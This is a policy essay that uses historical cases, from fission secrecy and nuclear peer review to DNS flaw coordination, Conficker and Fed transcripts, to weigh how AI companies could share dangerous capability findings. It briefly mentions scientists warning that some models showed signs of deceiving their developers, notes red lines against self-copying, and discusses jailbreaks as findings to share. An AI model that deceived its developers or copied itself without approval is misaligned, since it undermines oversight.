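Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, began looking for a nuclear chain reaction in 1933. If a neutron striking an atom released two more neutrons, each could strike another atom, and the energy released would grow explosively. Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret* that Szilard soon proposed sharing dangerous results only with nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. British physicists thought his chain reaction wouldn't work and took his patents as a sign that he wanted money.

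Szilard learned in New York in January 1939 that uranium atoms could split. He asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, for secrecy, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" Both men thought they were being cautious. Fermi wanted to play down an unlikely danger, and Szilard wanted to assume it was real and prepare for it.

On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a rival team in Paris. In his reminiscences, published in *The Intellectual Migration*, he recalled suggesting that physicists in England, France and America discuss the matter privately and publish nothing if a chain reaction looked possible. He also told Joliot to expect a cable if the Americans agreed on anything, but none came for weeks. Fermi wrote to Joliot two days after Szilard did and did not mention secrecy. In March the French team published its discovery that splitting uranium releases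 neutrons.

Szilard and his friends then made a better offer. Physicists would send their papers to journals as usual, to prove who was first, but the editors would delay printing them while laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark exchanged manuscripts. Two prominent British physicists promised their support. Joliot's team replied that the proposal was "very reasonable" but too late, and a day or two later decided to publish everything.

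Joliot disliked secrecy in principle, and his team also had practical reasons for refusing. They doubted that everyone would keep an unprecedented pact promoted, as far as they knew, by two refugees. If somebody else published first, the team could lose the credit and then the money for developing nuclear power. They also expected copies of the manuscripts to reach Germany and the Soviet Union anyway. And they had read a news release that wrongly said an American group had already announced the same discovery. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official American history from 1945, attributes Joliot's refusal to a single American publication, but Weart's fuller account makes it doubtful that correcting one misunderstanding would have changed his mind.

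The French team published its estimate of the number of neutrons on 22 April. Scientists in Britain and Germany read it and alerted their governments, and Soviet scientists may have done the same. One team's decision to publish had made everyone else's silence pointless, much as in the unilateralist's curse.

The Americans tried again in 1940. Szilard held back a paper and suggested paying young physicists, who had not yet made their names, extra if they gave up publications. The US government did nothing, and an admiral suggested that the physicists censor themselves. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin then proposed a committee to review papers before publication. He wrote to the journal editors, who agreed to send him anything on uranium. His committee sent the papers to specialists for comment, released the harmless ones and restricted the rest to a small number of researchers.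 Authors could expect their papers to be published eventually, with the original date and an acknowledgement of their public spirit.

In June 1940, two physicists at Berkeley published the first step towards making plutonium, without seeing the connection with bombs. Physicists as far away as Britain protested, and support for Breit's plan grew. Within weeks, his committee controlled all American publication on nuclear fission. It had no legal power, but it could work through the few journals that published nearly all important American physics papers. Physicists also cooperated because France was falling to the German army and they would still get credit for withheld papers later.

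At least two of the withheld papers could have helped Germany. Louis Turner of Princeton had described, without realising it, the easiest route to a bomb. Fermi and Herbert Anderson had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it a good material for slowing neutrons in a reactor. German physicists measured carbon's absorption themselves, got the wrong answer and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart thinks that publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. The historian Mark Walker has since argued that German army officials knew purer carbon would work but thought heavy water was cheaper, in which case withholding the figure mattered less.

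The silence in scientific journals also alerted a young Soviet physicist, Georgy Flerov, to Western work on a bomb. He had helped discover in 1940 that uranium sometimes splits by itself. According to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, he was serving in the Red Army when he noticed that articles on nuclear physics had vanished from recent foreign journals, and he concluded that Western scientists were building a bomb. He wrote to Stalin and to the physicist Igor Kurchatov in 1942, according to Nuclear Museum, and the next year the army recalled him from the front to work on the Soviet project.

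Soviet agents in London had reported on British bomb research in 1941, and Stalin's officials had that intelligence as well as Flerov's letter, so it would be an overstatement to say that the missing papers started the Soviet bomb programme. But Flerov inferred that the American work existed without help from spies. Breit's committee had kept the details secret, but he was one of the few readers who could interpret the gap in publications. Rival AI companies read one another's reports much more closely than Flerov could read American journals in wartime, so they would probably notice a similar gap sooner.

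The army began to relax these restrictions soon after the war. APS News (2024) describes a 1946 statement calling for the release of withheld research wherever this would not endanger national security.

### Power companies inspect each other

In September 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. Operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water, but they recovered in time. Eighteen months later the same thing happened at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where part of the reactor core melted. Nobody had properly warned the operators there about the Ohio incident.

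The power companies responded by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979. Every American company that runs a nuclear plant belongs to it. About every two years, a team that includes staff from other companies spends around two weeks at each plant, watching people work and checking procedures. The team discusses its criticisms with the managers, and INPO sends the chief executive a confidential report with a grade from 1 (best) to 5. INPO also collects accounts of failures and near misses from all the plants and circulates the lessons.

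Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) is the standard study of how this system worked in its early years. It describes an annual meeting at which the head of INPO showed the chief executives every company's grade, by name. Everyone in the room knew who had the worst plant, but the public heard nothing, which was the reverse of the Chatham House Rule. The companies' mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, also considered the grades when it set premiums, so a poor grade could raise a company's premiums.

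Rees's title refers to the companies' shared fate. Another serious accident could have turned the public against every reactor in the country, and federal law requires all reactor owners to help pay for a major accident at any reactor. Most power companies were also regional monopolies at the time, so they lost few customers by helping each other. AI companies share some of the reputational risk, but they compete for the same customers and staff, and one company's disaster might send business to the others.

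Peer pressure could fail even under these favourable conditions. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting much improvement. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then sent a scathing assessment to the leaders of the company that ran the plant, and the company's top executives soon left. Rees concluded that INPO drew much of its authority from having the NRC behind it.

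American plants improved. In 1980 the average reactor had about seven automatic emergency shutdowns a year, compared with about one by the mid-1990s. Reactors produced about 56% of their maximum possible output in 1980 and 88% in 2000. INPO's share of the credit is hard to determine because every company joined, leaving no group for comparison, and the NRC imposed sweeping new requirements at the same time. The economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram (2012) found that deregulating electricity markets and consolidating ownership were associated with a 10% rise in operating performance, which probably explains some of the later gain. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse found that acid had eaten a large cavity in the reactor's steel lid, which both INPO and the NRC had failed to catch.

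### Why didn't peer review prevent Fukushima?

In 1989, after the Chernobyl disaster, nuclear operators founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), an international counterpart to INPO. Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which ran the Fukushima Daiichi plant, was a member. Like INPO's, WANO's reviews were confidential, but they were less frequent and had weaker support from insurers and regulators.

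TEPCO already had a history of concealment. In 2002 it admitted that its staff had falsified safety records for years. An engineer who had worked for a contractor had told the Japanese government about this in 2000, and officials passed his name to the company.

In 2008 TEPCO staff calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at Fukushima Daiichi, far above the level the plant could withstand. Managers asked for more study instead of building defences. According to the official inquiries, TEPCO didn't give the regulator this figure until 7 March 2011, four days before a tsunami of about that height disabled the plant's cooling systems. The case closely resembles an AI capability finding because the company had an alarming but uncertain result that no outsider could have produced easily, and acting on it would have been expensive.

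In 2012 the Japanese parliament's commission called the Fukushima accident man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. WANO's reviewers could hardly have corrected that collusion. They also concentrated on how staff ran a plant and mostly did not assess whether its design could survive a flood. After the accident, WANO extended its reviews to design and emergency planning and held them more often. A forum of AI companies could similarly miss serious dangers if its members compared their testing procedures but never asked to see the most worrying results.

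### Can the public read the reports?

In 1982, INPO began giving the NRC copies of its reports on failures and near misses, on condition that the NRC wouldn't release them without permission. The Critical Mass Energy Project, a group linked to the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, asked for them under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which exempts confidential commercial information. The dispute became *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC*, and in 1992 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the NRC by seven votes to four.

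The group argued that the NRC could order the companies to hand over the reports, so it didn't need to promise secrecy. The majority left that choice to the NRC and created a more protective test for information that companies give voluntarily. Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who joined the Supreme Court the following year, dissented. She wanted judges to keep asking whether publication would do harm, instead of deferring to what companies usually keep private.

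The Supreme Court went further in 2019, in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*. A South Dakota newspaper had asked how much money each shop received through the food stamp programme. The Court voted six to three to reject the old requirement to show substantial competitive harm.

| Ruling | Which information? | When is it confidential? |
|---|---|---|
| *National Parks* (1974) | All commercial information | If release would probably make it harder for the government to get such information, or substantially harm the company's competitive position |
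| *Critical Mass* (1992) | Information given voluntarily | If the company would not normally release it to the public |
| *Argus Leader* (2019) | Information given voluntarily or under a legal duty | If the company normally and actually keeps it private, at least when the government has promised to do so too |

The Court left open whether information can be confidential without such a promise. Congress had also amended FOIA in 2016 so that agencies must reasonably foresee harm from a record's release before withholding it. In 2022, the federal appeals court in New York held that, for commercial information, this means harm to the company's commercial or financial interests. That ruling brought back part of the older test.

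These rulings make it safer for a company to warn a regulator, but they protect bad news about a reactor as readily as they protect a trade secret. An AI company that voluntarily gave the government its hazardous laboratory plan could probably rely on them, but it would be harder to rely on them for the kinds of test results the company normally publishes.

### What did Pugwash achieve?

The Pugwash conferences are named after a village in Nova Scotia, where 22 scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in July 1957 to discuss nuclear weapons. They attended as individuals and spoke privately, but the Soviet authorities decided which Soviet scientists could go, and delegates reported back. An American who explained something to a Soviet physicist could therefore reasonably hope that the Soviet government would hear about it. This made Pugwash an early example of a Track 2 dialogue, in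 which unofficial experts hold private talks that often reach their governments.

The Pugwash conferences carried specific technical ideas to governments. In 1962 the two superpowers were arguing over how to check that neither was testing bombs underground. American and Soviet scientists at a Pugwash meeting in London proposed sealed automatic instruments, or "black boxes", that would record earth tremors without foreign inspectors having to live nearby. In December Nikita Khrushchev took up the idea and offered to accept three such stations on Soviet territory. But the two governments couldn't agree on the number of inspections, and their 1963 treaty left out underground tests, so it needed no black boxes. The proposal therefore had little effect on the treaty, which Pugwash's admirers often credit to the conferences.

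The influence of private dialogue on missile defence policy is more contested. At a meeting in India in 1964, the American scientists Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann argued that defences against missiles would speed up the arms race, since each side would build more missiles to get through them. Soviet leaders rejected this view at first, but in 1972 they signed a treaty that strictly limited such defences. Matthew Evangelista argues in *Unarmed Forces* (1999) that years of contact with Western scientists helped to change Soviet minds. But the US defence secretary had made the same argument to the Soviet premier in 1967, and both countries had found that missile defences were expensive and unreliable. The scientists may have made Soviet leaders more receptive to the argument, but it is hard to show that the treaty depended on them.

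Participants wrote much of Pugwash's early history, and they had reason to remember its successes. The 1995 Nobel Peace Prize, which Pugwash shared with Joseph Rotblat, one of its founders, added to its reputation. More recent historians, including Alison Kraft and Carola Sachse, have used archives to describe a less independent organisation that faced pressure and suspicion from governments on both sides. Its main contribution was probably to build trust and familiarity with technical arguments, effects that historians can trace only indirectly.

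Scientists outside government have sometimes exchanged measurements as well as arguments. In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to install seismometers near the main Soviet nuclear test site. The American team gathered data on how tremors travelled there, which helped to show that outsiders could detect secret tests. The Soviet government, which wanted to prove that it had stopped testing, permitted the work, and neither side had to reveal how to build a better weapon.

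### Have AI dialogues carried a capability finding?

The International Dialogues on AI Safety most closely resemble Pugwash. They began in Britain in October 2023 and have brought together senior Chinese and Western scientists, including the Turing Award winners Andrew Yao and Yoshua Bengio. In Beijing in March 2024, participants agreed on "red lines" that no AI system should cross, such as copying itself without human approval or helping someone build weapons of mass destruction. In Shanghai in 2025, they warned that some models had shown signs of deceiving their developers, but companies and researchers had already reported this publicly.

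The Financial Times reported in January 2024 that staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere had met Chinese experts privately in Geneva in 2023 to discuss AI risks. The companies' staff could have described an alarming test there, but the reported subjects were research cooperation and safety standards. In *From Geneva*, Hass and Edelman discuss another private dialogue, on AI and national security, in which Edelman had taken part for seven years. They mention shared concerns about AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological risks, which is also less specific than telling a rival what a particular model did.

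Official talks on AI between the United States and China have started slowly. After working-level talks in Geneva in 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. In May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to hold new AI talks. AsiaOne's *US, China to hold AI talks in September, sources say* (2026) reports that analysts expected Beijing to raise Anthropic's Mythos, and that China wanted technical discussions. Chinese authorities were also considering limits on foreign access to their own most powerful models.

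Former American officials thought that Washington could learn about Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities through dialogue, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). Chinese officials can presumably see the same advantage for themselves, which gives each side a reason to listen carefully and disclose little.

According to an unnamed source in Reuters' *US, China Gear Up For Mid-September AI Safety Talks* (2026), Washington suggested that American and Chinese AI companies "police themselves" and share information to prevent AI-linked cyberattacks. This might have led companies to exchange findings directly. But American companies are already unsure how much they can lawfully tell each other, so they would probably be even more cautious with Chinese ones.

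The governments settled on a narrower arrangement. On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the United States had proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could affect national security. Sedensky (2026), in *Bessent*, notes that Chinese state media mentioned only issues "relating to AI", but within a week both governments had confirmed that they would set up a channel for AI incidents, CBS News reported. The White House also promised a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

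The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release. Such an exchange could be useful, but a country can explain how it tests for a dangerous ability without saying which of its models has it.

A week later, public statements still didn't say who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The main AI result Bessent announced after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen was an agreement that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also quotes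 his televised warning about "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

There is no public record that any of these dialogues was used to share a capability finding. One may have been used that way in secret, and a successful private warning might leave no trace for years. But the alert channel, like most of the reporting laws, is for incidents, so it may not cover a dangerous ability that a developer finds in testing. The finding that most clearly reached the other side was the one about Mythos, which Anthropic had announced publicly in April.

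## What did private sharing do for cybersecurity?

Security researchers have shared dangerous findings in private for decades, and they can sometimes measure the effects. Anyone who runs a busy internet server can see how many of the computers contacting it still have a known flaw. Researchers can therefore say fairly precisely what a secret meeting in 2008 achieved and what harm a leak did.

### The Kaminsky flaw, 2008

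In early 2008, Dan Kaminsky, an American security researcher, was looking for a faster way to stream video when he found a flaw in the domain name system (DNS). DNS servers turn a name such as google.com into the numerical address of a computer. A server that doesn't have an address stored queries another server and stores the answer for a while. To guard against forgeries, it attaches a random number, chosen from about 65,000 possible values, to each query and accepts only a reply with the same number. An attacker could try to guess the number before the real reply arrived, but got few chances because the server soon had a stored answer and stopped sending queries.

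Kaminsky's attack made the server look up names that don't exist, such as 1.google.com and then 2.google.com. The server had no stored answers for these, so the attacker could keep guessing. One correct guess could divert everything meant for google.com. According to MIT Technology Review's *The Flaw at the Heart of the Internet* (2008), his test attacks worked in as little as 10 seconds.

The flaw lay in the design of DNS, so no single company could fix it. Kaminsky phoned Paul Vixie, whose non-profit supported the most common DNS software, and Vixie told him never to describe the flaw on a mobile phone again. Sixteen DNS experts and vendors met on 31 March at a Microsoft office in Redmond, Washington. Santa Clara Magazine's *Internet, We Have a Problem* reports that many of them didn't know what the meeting was about when Kaminsky began to speak.

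As a stopgap, the group decided that each server would also vary the port, a numbered channel on the computer, from which it sent its questions. An attacker would then have to guess two numbers, which raised the number of possibilities from about 65,000 to roughly a billion. Attackers often study a patch to find the hole it closes, so the companies agreed to release their patches on the same day, 8 July. Kaminsky asked other researchers not to speculate publicly for 30 days, after which he would explain the flaw at Black Hat, a security conference in August.

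Many more companies had to know about the flaw before July, so the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which helps vendors coordinate repairs, contacted about 150 of them. It first sent a survey without details of the flaw to find out which companies wrote their own DNS software, then sent the technical description and the timetable. *Responsible Disclosure* (Faber, 2008), the centre's own case study, concludes that the 14 weeks between the meeting and the patch added very little risk.

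The flaw stayed secret for less than two weeks after the patch came out. Some researchers suspected a publicity stunt, among them Thomas Ptacek of Matasano Security, so Kaminsky explained the flaw to him and another sceptic on a conference call, and both changed their minds. Then Halvar Flake, a German researcher who thought silence was the greater danger, read some basic material, including German Wikipedia's article on DNS, and posted a guess about the flaw. On 21 July a detailed explanation appeared on Matasano's website. The company quickly removed it, but copies had already spread. Sample attack code followed two days later, and by 30 July there were confirmed attacks.

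Schneier, in *The DNS Vulnerability*, was surprised that the details of the flaw had stayed secret so long when so many people knew them, and he assumed that criminals already had them. Faber's notes on underground chat rooms give little support to that assumption. They record one amused reply to the announcement, and then links to the leaked explanation. The vendors seem to have kept the secret well. It came out through an outsider's guess and through a firm where one employee knew the details because Kaminsky had needed to persuade a critic.

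Estimates of how many systems were still vulnerable when the details came out depend on whose systems were counted. *Researcher Urges Prompt Patch to Fix DNS Flaw* (Prince, 2008) gives Kaminsky's figures from a test on his website, whose users were probably more careful than average. *Patching Nameservers* (Lendl and Kaplan, 2008) uses records from a server that handles Austrian web addresses.

| Group | Vulnerable at the start | Vulnerable around the time of the leak |
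|---|---|---|
| Users of Kaminsky's online test | 86% | 52% |
| Home users in Faber's data | 70% | About 47% |
| Organisations' servers in Faber's data | 62% | About half |
| Austrian DNS servers | About 85% | More than two-thirds |

Faber's figures also allow a rough estimate of the leak's harm. The share of organisations' servers that were patched rose by about eight percentage points a week. The leak came 16 days before Kaminsky's talk, so about 18% of those servers were probably patched after attackers had the details instead of before. The pace stayed steady through late July, which suggests that few administrators patched sooner because they heard about the leak.

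Flake's objection to the silence is still partly right. The patch caused problems with some company firewalls, and administrators had to decide whether to install it without knowing what it was for. But a lack of detail doesn't explain most of the delay. In November 2008, four months after the patch, one in four DNS servers still didn't have it. eWeek's *One in Four DNS Servers Unpatched for Kaminsky Security Flaw, Study Finds* reports that more than 45% of those asked why lacked the staff or other resources, and 30% had never heard of the flaw.

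### Who contributes to a standing exchange?

Kaminsky could gather the right people because Vixie knew them. Standing bodies are meant to make sharing depend less on luck. In the United States the main ones are the ISACs, which industries began to set up after President Clinton called for them in 1998. A bank that receives a new kind of fraudulent email, for example, can send it to the financial industry's ISAC. Analysts there check it, remove the bank's name if asked, add a Traffic Light Protocol label and send a warning to the other members.

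The North American Electric Reliability Corporation runs the electricity industry's ISAC and also enforces mandatory security standards on many of the ISAC's members. It has to keep its enforcement staff away from the information members share, or members would have good reason to share less. An AI forum inside a government testing body would need a similar barrier.

Nine of the 14 federal agencies that the Government Accountability Office audited also shared threat information through ISACs, according to MSSP Alert's *GAO Warns Information Sharing Needed to Defend Critical Infrastructure from Cyber Attackers*. But ISACs seldom publish figures on which members contribute and which only read the warnings. The best audited evidence comes from the government's own exchange, Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), which CISA has run since 2016.

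AIS passes on "indicators", such as the internet address of a server that attackers use, in a form that software can read and act on immediately. AIS is free, and an indicator is far less sensitive than a finding about a company's own product, so this kind of sharing should be easy. The figures below come from *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), an audit by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general (DHS OIG).

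| Year | Indicators and defensive measures shared | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 12.0 million | 304 |
| 2021 | 9.9 million | 150 |
| 2022 | 0.8 million | 135 |
| 2023 | 1.1 million | 88 |
| 2024 | 10.3 million | 105 |

The number of indicators shared through AIS fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022, mostly because one federal agency that had supplied about nine million of them left. The Washington Times (2024) quotes the inspector general's explanation that this "key federal agency" stopped sharing because of unspecified security concerns about moving information from its own system to AIS. Companies' fear of lawsuits or rivals did not cause its departure. AIS also lost participants because CISA had no strategy for recruiting and keeping contributors, according to The Record.

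The recovery in 2024 was just as lopsided. A private cybersecurity platform joined in March and supplied 89% of the indicators in the collection open to all participants and 83% of those in the federal one. Without that platform, the year's total would have been between one and two million indicators. If the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) publishes a count of its members' exchanges, it should therefore also say how many companies contributed.

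The volume of information shared is a poor measure of its value. DHS OIG (2022) found that CISA had made limited progress in improving the quality of the information even as participation grew. The participants who replied to the inspector general for the 2025 audit said AIS was useful, but they were only 10 of the 135 he contacted, and none were federal agencies. MeriTalk reports that a joint review by several inspectors general concluded that sharing had improved in 2021 and 2022. That review covered sharing across the government, so its conclusion could be correct even though AIS was shrinking.

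### What does the 2015 Act protect?

Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 to remove companies' legal reasons for not sharing cyber threat information. A company that follows the Act's rules is protected from lawsuits over the sharing itself. Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026* reports that the shared information is exempt from the Freedom of Information Act and that sharing it doesn't waive legal privilege. The Act also includes an antitrust exemption for exchanging cyber threat information and limits how regulators can use what a company shares, according to Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Through September 2026*. Before sharing, a company must remove personal information that isn't directly related to the threat. Sharing is voluntary, and recipients don't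 have to act on what they receive.

This is close to the package of safe harbours proposed for AI findings, but the Act covers only cyber threat indicators and defensive measures. A flaw that an AI model finds in a web browser should qualify. A jailbreak is harder to classify. If it lets one customer read another's data, it looks like an ordinary security breach, but if it gets a model to explain how to grow a pathogen, it doesn't obviously threaten the security of a computer system. The hazardous laboratory plan falls outside the Act.

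The protections have also been unreliable. They expired on 30 September 2025, after ten years. Companies could still share, but Mondaq's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Lapses* warned that the Act would not protect exchanges made after that date. Congress revived the Act on 12 November, but only until 30 January 2026. A law signed on 3 February extended it to 30 September 2026 and applied retroactively to the original expiry, as *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* explains. Companies that had kept sharing in October were therefore protected in the end, but they could not have counted on this at the time.

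A further stopgap moved the expiry to 11 December 2026. Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend the protections to 2035, according to *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The Trump administration also wants a renewal of several years. According to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), the main obstacle has been Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee and insists on adding a provision about speech. On 8 December the House introduced a spending bill with another short extension, according to *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* (Matishak, 2026).

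The think tank CNAS (2026) argued in March that the uncertainty came at the worst possible moment, because AI companies now have models that find large numbers of software flaws and need to join these exchanges. That is a good reason to renew the Act, but legal protection isn't enough to make people contribute, since AIS lost 93% of its indicators while all the protections were in force.

### What could an informal group do about Conficker?

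Conficker was a worm, a program that spreads by itself from computer to computer. It appeared in November 2008, about four weeks after Microsoft released a patch against it. Every day, each infected machine generated a list of 250 web addresses and tried to contact them for new instructions. If the worm's unknown author registered even one of those addresses, millions of computers might receive instructions from it.

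Researchers worked out how the worm generated its list and began to register the addresses before the author could, sometimes by hand and at their own expense. By February 2009 the effort had grown into the Conficker Working Group, which included Microsoft, antivirus companies, academics and the firms that manage domains such as .com. The group had no contract and little formal structure. Many members were competitors, so they kept their data about infected machines at a neutral site, the Georgia Institute of Technology. ICANN, which coordinates the world's domain names, waived its registration fees, and the Chinese authorities agreed to block the addresses under .cn.

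The author then released a version that would generate 50,000 addresses a day from 1 April, spread across the domains of more than 100 countries. The group had less than three weeks to reach all the registries, and nearly all of them cooperated. Members missed a few addresses in March, which helped the author upgrade some of the nearly one million machines that moved to the new version, but nothing happened on 1 April.

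The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a lessons-learned report for the Department of Homeland Security, draws on interviews with 15 members of the group. Almost all of them thought the group had kept the worm's author from using it for a major attack. However, they were judging their own work, and nobody knows whether the author ever planned such an attack. They judged the effort to clean infected computers much more harshly. One member called it an "absolute failure", and at least five million machines still had the worm.

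The difference comes mostly from how many people had to act. About a hundred registries controlled the addresses, and a few well-connected people could find a contact at each. Cleaning the machines meant reaching millions of owners through internet providers the group hardly knew. Some owners had counterfeit copies of Windows and couldn't get the patch.

Growth also strained the trust that had made the group work. Nearly everyone on the original mailing list knew each other. By late March the list had at least 300 members, and some worried that the worm's author was reading it. The group split into smaller teams and vetted people again. But staying small also had a drawback, since one researcher who could have helped said that "nobody invited us". One member concluded, "At some point you have to give information to those you don't trust."

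US government officials joined the mailing lists and took information from them, but gave little back except through personal contacts. Members were annoyed to learn that classified briefings had repeated their research word for word without credit. Omitting the source can also mislead officials, because someone who reads the same unconfirmed analysis in two places may take it for two independent findings. A government that receives AI test results through several private channels could easily make the same mistake.

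The volunteers had expected a short campaign. A year later they were still blocking tens of thousands of addresses a day and had not agreed when to stop, and several described burnout. One thought that another criminal program, Zeus, had grown so large partly because everyone was busy with Conficker. The volunteers' most common advice to their earlier selves was to prepare for a longer fight. Several also wanted a paid staff of at most four or five people.

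### Which AI findings are like software flaws?

FMF members exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats, and capabilities. Cybersecurity has long experience with the first two, but not with capabilities. A software flaw usually has an owner who can fix it, a patch, and a date after which secrecy protects few people. Those features made the Kaminsky embargo workable, but AI findings vary widely in how far they share them.

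| Finding | Who can fix it? | How good is the fix? | When can secrecy end? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flaw that a model finds in other software | The software's maker | Usually complete, once users install it | When most users have the patch |
| A jailbreak of a model on the developer's own servers | The developer | Often partial, because variants may still work | After the repair, or on a set date |
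| A jailbreak of a model that people have downloaded | Nobody, for the copies already out | Poor | No obvious date |
| A general ability to help with weapons work | No single party | Partial, through safeguards and outside defences | No obvious date |

A browser flaw found by a model is still an ordinary software flaw, so the existing methods suit it, including the clearinghouse under Executive Order 14409. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* recommends that advanced models look for such flaws and that human experts, often with help from the same models, write and deploy the patches. Installation is likely to be the weak point, because administrators who lack time to install one patch won't keep up with hundreds. In 2008 the whole industry and much of the press were talking about a single patch, and a quarter of servers still lacked it four months later.

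A fix for a jailbreak can reach users faster than the DNS patch did. If a model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can change its safeguards for every user at once, without waiting for thousands of administrators to install an update. But the change may stop only the known wording of an attack. The DNS patch was also a stopgap that made an attack harder but not impossible, though engineers could calculate how much harder, while a developer fixing a jailbreak has to keep testing. When several companies' models share a weakness, the first company to announce a fix could also alert attackers that the other models are vulnerable. The vendors at Redmond solved that problem by agreeing to release their patches on the same date.

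A general ability to help with weapons work has no comparable owner. The developer can train its model to refuse or can filter the answers, but the danger remains if another company builds an equally capable model without those safeguards, which may not take long. In Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole argued that the hacking abilities of the newest models followed a visible trend and should have surprised nobody. If abilities in biology develop in a similar way, a finding about one model also helps predict what rival models will be able to do.

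This makes Conficker a better precedent than Kaminsky's flaw for findings of that kind. The group contained the danger without removing it, by acting at a point that a limited number of organisations controlled, and had to keep doing so for as long as the infected machines existed. For the company with the laboratory plan, DNA suppliers might be such a point. An embargo on that part of the finding could end once the suppliers have updated their screening, since that part does have an owner and a patch.

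For the rest of the finding, the company and its forum would have to decide for themselves when secrecy should end. They could agree to reconsider every six months, or as soon as anyone can download a model with the same ability, because hiding that such models exist would then protect almost no one. The instructions for making the weapon would still be dangerous and might have to stay secret indefinitely.

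## What do closed forums bring out, and what do they suppress?

People who set up closed forums usually assume that members will say more if nobody can quote them. The best test of this comes from the US Federal Reserve, where members of one committee believed for years that their discussions were private and then learned that the public would read them.

### The Federal Reserve's unexpected transcripts

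The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) meets eight times a year to set American interest rates. All 19 members join the discussion, but only 12 vote at any one time. Since the 1970s, staff had taped the meetings to help them write the minutes, and members thought the staff then erased the tapes. The staff did record over them, but they kept typed transcripts. Most members learned this in October 1993, when a congressman was pressing the Fed to be more open. The Fed soon agreed to publish the old transcripts after a five-year delay, and members assumed it would do the same with new ones.

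Federal Reserve chairman Alan Greenspan warned Congress that the Fed's policymakers wouldn't test half-formed ideas on each other if the public could read them, and that the record would become "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, tested this fear by looking at what members said as well as how they voted. The discussions matter because the votes were nearly always unanimous or close to it. In an earlier study, Meade had found that members voiced disagreement with Greenspan's proposals about 30% of the time but voted against them less than 10% of the time. Meade and Stasavage compared the discussions before and after October 1993 and found that members became less willing to voice dissent once they expected publication. But the economy and other things also changed in those years, and a simple before-and-after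 comparison can't fully separate their effects from the effect of expecting publication.

Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018) found a way around this problem in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*. They reasoned that publication would matter most to newcomers, who still had a reputation to make, while a change in the economy would affect everyone in the room. They used software to sort the words of 149 meetings into topics, then followed the 19 people who were members in late 1993 for four years on either side of the change in publication policy. They also split each meeting into the part where members present prepared views of the economy and the part where they react to the chairman's proposal on interest rates.

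| What Hansen and colleagues measured | Average change after 1993 | Extra change for a newcomer, compared with a member with 20 more years at the Fed |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers cited, economy discussion | +53% | +48% |
| Numbers cited, interest-rate discussion | +45% | +78% |
| Separate statements, interest-rate discussion | −16% | −34% |
| Questions asked, interest-rate discussion | −29% | −52% |
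| Estimated chance of not dissenting | No clear change | +3.5% |

After the change, members gave longer, more scripted speeches and had less back-and-forth. Newcomers in particular asked fewer questions, kept to a narrower range of topics when discussing interest rates and were less likely to disagree with Greenspan. But they also prepared better, bringing more data and raising a wider range of topics in the first part of the meeting. Their colleagues, especially Greenspan, then took up more of the newcomers' topics than before. Hansen and colleagues concluded that better preparation mattered at least as much as the loss of candour.

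The evidence on dissent is fairly thin. Across the whole committee, the estimated chance of dissent didn't clearly change. When Hansen and colleagues used Meade and Stasavage's measure of dissent in their newcomer comparison, the result was in the same direction but not statistically significant. The drop in questions is much larger. Part of the average drop may come from the Fed's decision to edit the transcripts lightly after 1993, since an editor might remove brief interruptions. But editing wouldn't easily explain why newcomers changed so much more than veterans. When the researchers tested the comparison as if the change had happened in October 1990, they found hardly any such difference.

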